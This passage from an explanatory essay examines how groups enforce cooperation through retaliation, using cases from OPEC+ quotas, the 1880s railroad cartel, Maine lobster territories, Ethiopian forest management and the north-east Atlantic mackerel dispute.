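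The alliance has meanwhile returned to arguing about quotas. It had planned to base its 2027 targets on a review of how much each member could produce. Iraq rejected the preliminary estimate of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and Kazakhstan also disputed its figure. On 29 November, members kept the existing targets for the first quarter and postponed the wider decision, possibly until June, as Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. The next day, Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026) reported that Iraq was demanding a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. Iraq's oil ministry has since denied that the country is considering leaving or has a dispute with Saudi Arabia, according to Lee (2026), in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*.

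### Price wars among the railroads

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s, when such agreements were still legal. The members agreed on how to divide the traffic, but each set its own rate. The committee's office reported each member's traffic every week. A railroad that lost traffic could not tell whether a rival had secretly cut its rate or shippers had chosen other lines that week. This kind of uncertainty leads to price wars in Green and Porter's theory.

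Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested for such wars with weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in rates and traffic. The data fitted better if the railroads had switched between cooperating and competing. By his estimates, rates were about 66 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars under the same conditions, and the railroads carried about a third less grain. Their combined revenue was still about 11 percent higher, so a week of war cost them roughly a tenth of their revenue and benefited their customers.

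Judging by press reports from the time, the cartel was in a price war in about 38 percent of these weeks, a larger share than Porter estimated. The main wars occurred in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and could last for months.

Economists have argued more about what triggered the price wars. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) compared Green and Porter's explanation with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which cartels struggle most when demand is temporarily high, because a member then gains most by undercutting the others. He found some support for Green and Porter. He also looked for signs of secret price cuts, which shouldn't occur in the equilibrium of Green and Porter's model.

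Mariuzzo and Walsh had better information about what the railroads could have expected. They used grain prices in Chicago and New York, including prices for future delivery, to calculate the transport rates that traders anticipated (*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, 2013, the published version of *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, 2009). They found that unexpected shocks in the commodity market, not the regular cycles of demand, set off the cartel's unstable periods. This is consistent with members punishing one another for results that nobody had caused, although a sudden shock could also have tempted a railroad to cheat.

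Cooperation returned after the early wars, which makes this the clearest of the cartel cases for untargeted retaliation. But all the cartel's members took part in the price wars, so the case doesn't show what a few retaliators could have done alone. Congress also banned such agreements in 1887, which left little time to test the arrangement further.

### Lobster territories in Maine

Fishers have often found ways to retaliate without punishing everyone. The anthropologist James Acheson spent years among the lobster fishers of Maine and described their unwritten rules in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). A state licence allowed its holder to set traps anywhere along the coast, but the fishers of each harbour claimed a territory and kept others out.

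Local fishers usually warned an intruder first, for example by tying two half-hitches of rope around the intruder's buoy or leaving the door of a trap open. If the traps stayed, a local fisher might cut the lines that connected them to their buoys, and the owner would lose the gear. The damage could increase if the intruder persisted. People who cut traps usually acted alone or in small groups and kept quiet about it, since it was illegal and the victim might retaliate.

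The equipment made this targeted punishment possible. Each fisher marked buoys with personal colours, so the others could tell who owned a trap without seeing who had set it. Cutting a line also left the punisher's neighbours free to keep fishing, whereas retaliating by setting more traps would have reduced everybody's catch.

Acheson observed that intruders often withdrew and that territories could last for decades. People probably defended boundaries because doing so protected their own catch as well as their neighbours'. Boundaries still moved when one harbour became stronger than another, and a dispute could turn into a "cut war" in which both sides destroyed large numbers of traps.

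The effect of these sanctions on lobster conservation is less clear. Acheson found better catches in territories that fishers defended strictly and where fewer boats were admitted. But the territorial rule mainly determined who could fish, while state laws protected small lobsters and egg-bearing females. Maine's later record catches probably owed much to warmer water and the decline of cod, which eat young lobsters.

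### Who patrols the forest?

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) linked cooperation in an experiment to the condition of a real commons. They studied 49 groups in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains that had received rights to manage a forest together. Members of each group played a public goods game once, with real money and an anonymous partner. The researchers identified conditional cooperators by the method Fischbacher and his colleagues had used in Zurich.

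About a third of the participants were conditional cooperators, but the share varied greatly between groups. Rustagi and his colleagues found that groups with a larger share had more healthy young trees per hectare, a sign that their forests were more likely to regenerate.

The groups also differed in how much time their members spent patrolling for people who cut wood illegally or let livestock graze on seedlings. Conditional cooperators patrolled more, which helped explain why their forests were in better condition. They could catch offenders instead of retaliating by felling trees, whereas in the laboratory they could respond to a partner's greed only by giving less.

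The study compares groups and doesn't track compliance before and after retaliation. A healthy forest might also make its users more willing to cooperate, or some other advantage might explain both. Even so, the study is good evidence that people who cooperate conditionally in a game are also more likely to take on enforcement, at least where they can direct it at offenders. It doesn't show how few conditional cooperators a group needs, because the forests improved with their share of the group, with no clear threshold for recovery.

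### Rival quotas for mackerel

The mackerel fishery in the north-east Atlantic is a less encouraging example. The fish swim through the waters of several countries and into international waters where Russia also fishes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a total catch each year, but the countries have to agree on how to divide it.

The dispute began when mackerel spread north-west. Iceland's catch rose from almost nothing in 2005 to more than 110,000 tonnes in 2008, and Iceland demanded a share that the European Union and Norway considered far too large. In 2010, the Faroe Islands abandoned their old share and roughly tripled their quota, to 85,000 tonnes. The EU, Norway and the Faroes reached an agreement in March 2014 that left Iceland out. Iceland responded by setting its own quota of 147,547 tonnes, according to IceNews' *Iceland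 sets mackerel quota* (2014).

That agreement lapsed after Britain left the EU, and countries began raising their quotas again. For 2021, Norway raised its quota from 22.5 to 35 percent of the recommended catch, and the Faroes raised theirs from 12.6 to 19.6 percent. Each country could say that it respected the scientific advice because it had calculated its quota as a share of the recommended catch, but all the countries' shares added up to about 141 percent.

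The motives behind this apparent retaliation by overuse are not entirely clear. As mackerel moved into their waters, Iceland and the Faroes had grounds to ask for more, whatever the others did, and Norway argued that its share should reflect how much of the stock lived in its zone. A large catch also gives a country a stronger claim in later negotiations. Governments would have raised their quotas whether they wanted to punish their neighbours, improve their bargaining position or simply catch more fish.

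The higher quotas did not bring the other countries back to a common rule. Norway, the Faroes and the UK reached an agreement in June 2024, and Iceland joined them in a new arrangement in December 2025, but the EU stayed out. For 2026, Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which the European Commission described as 22.5 percent of the total allowable catch. That implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, far above the 174,000 that ICES recommended.

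The scientific advice for 2027 is more hopeful. Jonassen (2026) reports in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* that ICES recommends a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes, about twice its previous figure, because it now estimates that the spawning stock is above the precautionary limit. But NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut. Both can be right if the cut is measured against the catch expected in 2026, which would then be about 395,000 tonnes, more than double what ICES had recommended for that year.

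Governments have had some success with measures aimed at one offender. In 2013, after the Faroes sharply increased their herring quota, the EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel and closed its ports to boats carrying them. It lifted the ban a year later, when the Faroes adopted a much lower herring quota. The mackerel agreement of 2014 may also have helped, so the sanctions were probably not the only cause. But they put pressure on the Faroes without removing more fish from the sea.

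The countries of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission are now trying something similar with Russia. Since 28 August 2026, they have limited its mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Vessels from other member countries may not refuel boats with catches above the limit or take fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland have also closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit allows. It is too early to know whether Russia will comply.

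The measures against Russia also leave the dispute among the other countries unresolved. *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that European supermarkets are demanding a lasting settlement for mackerel and herring. British fishers and processors welcomed the higher recommended catch for 2027, but *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that they were still calling for a wider international agreement in October 2026.
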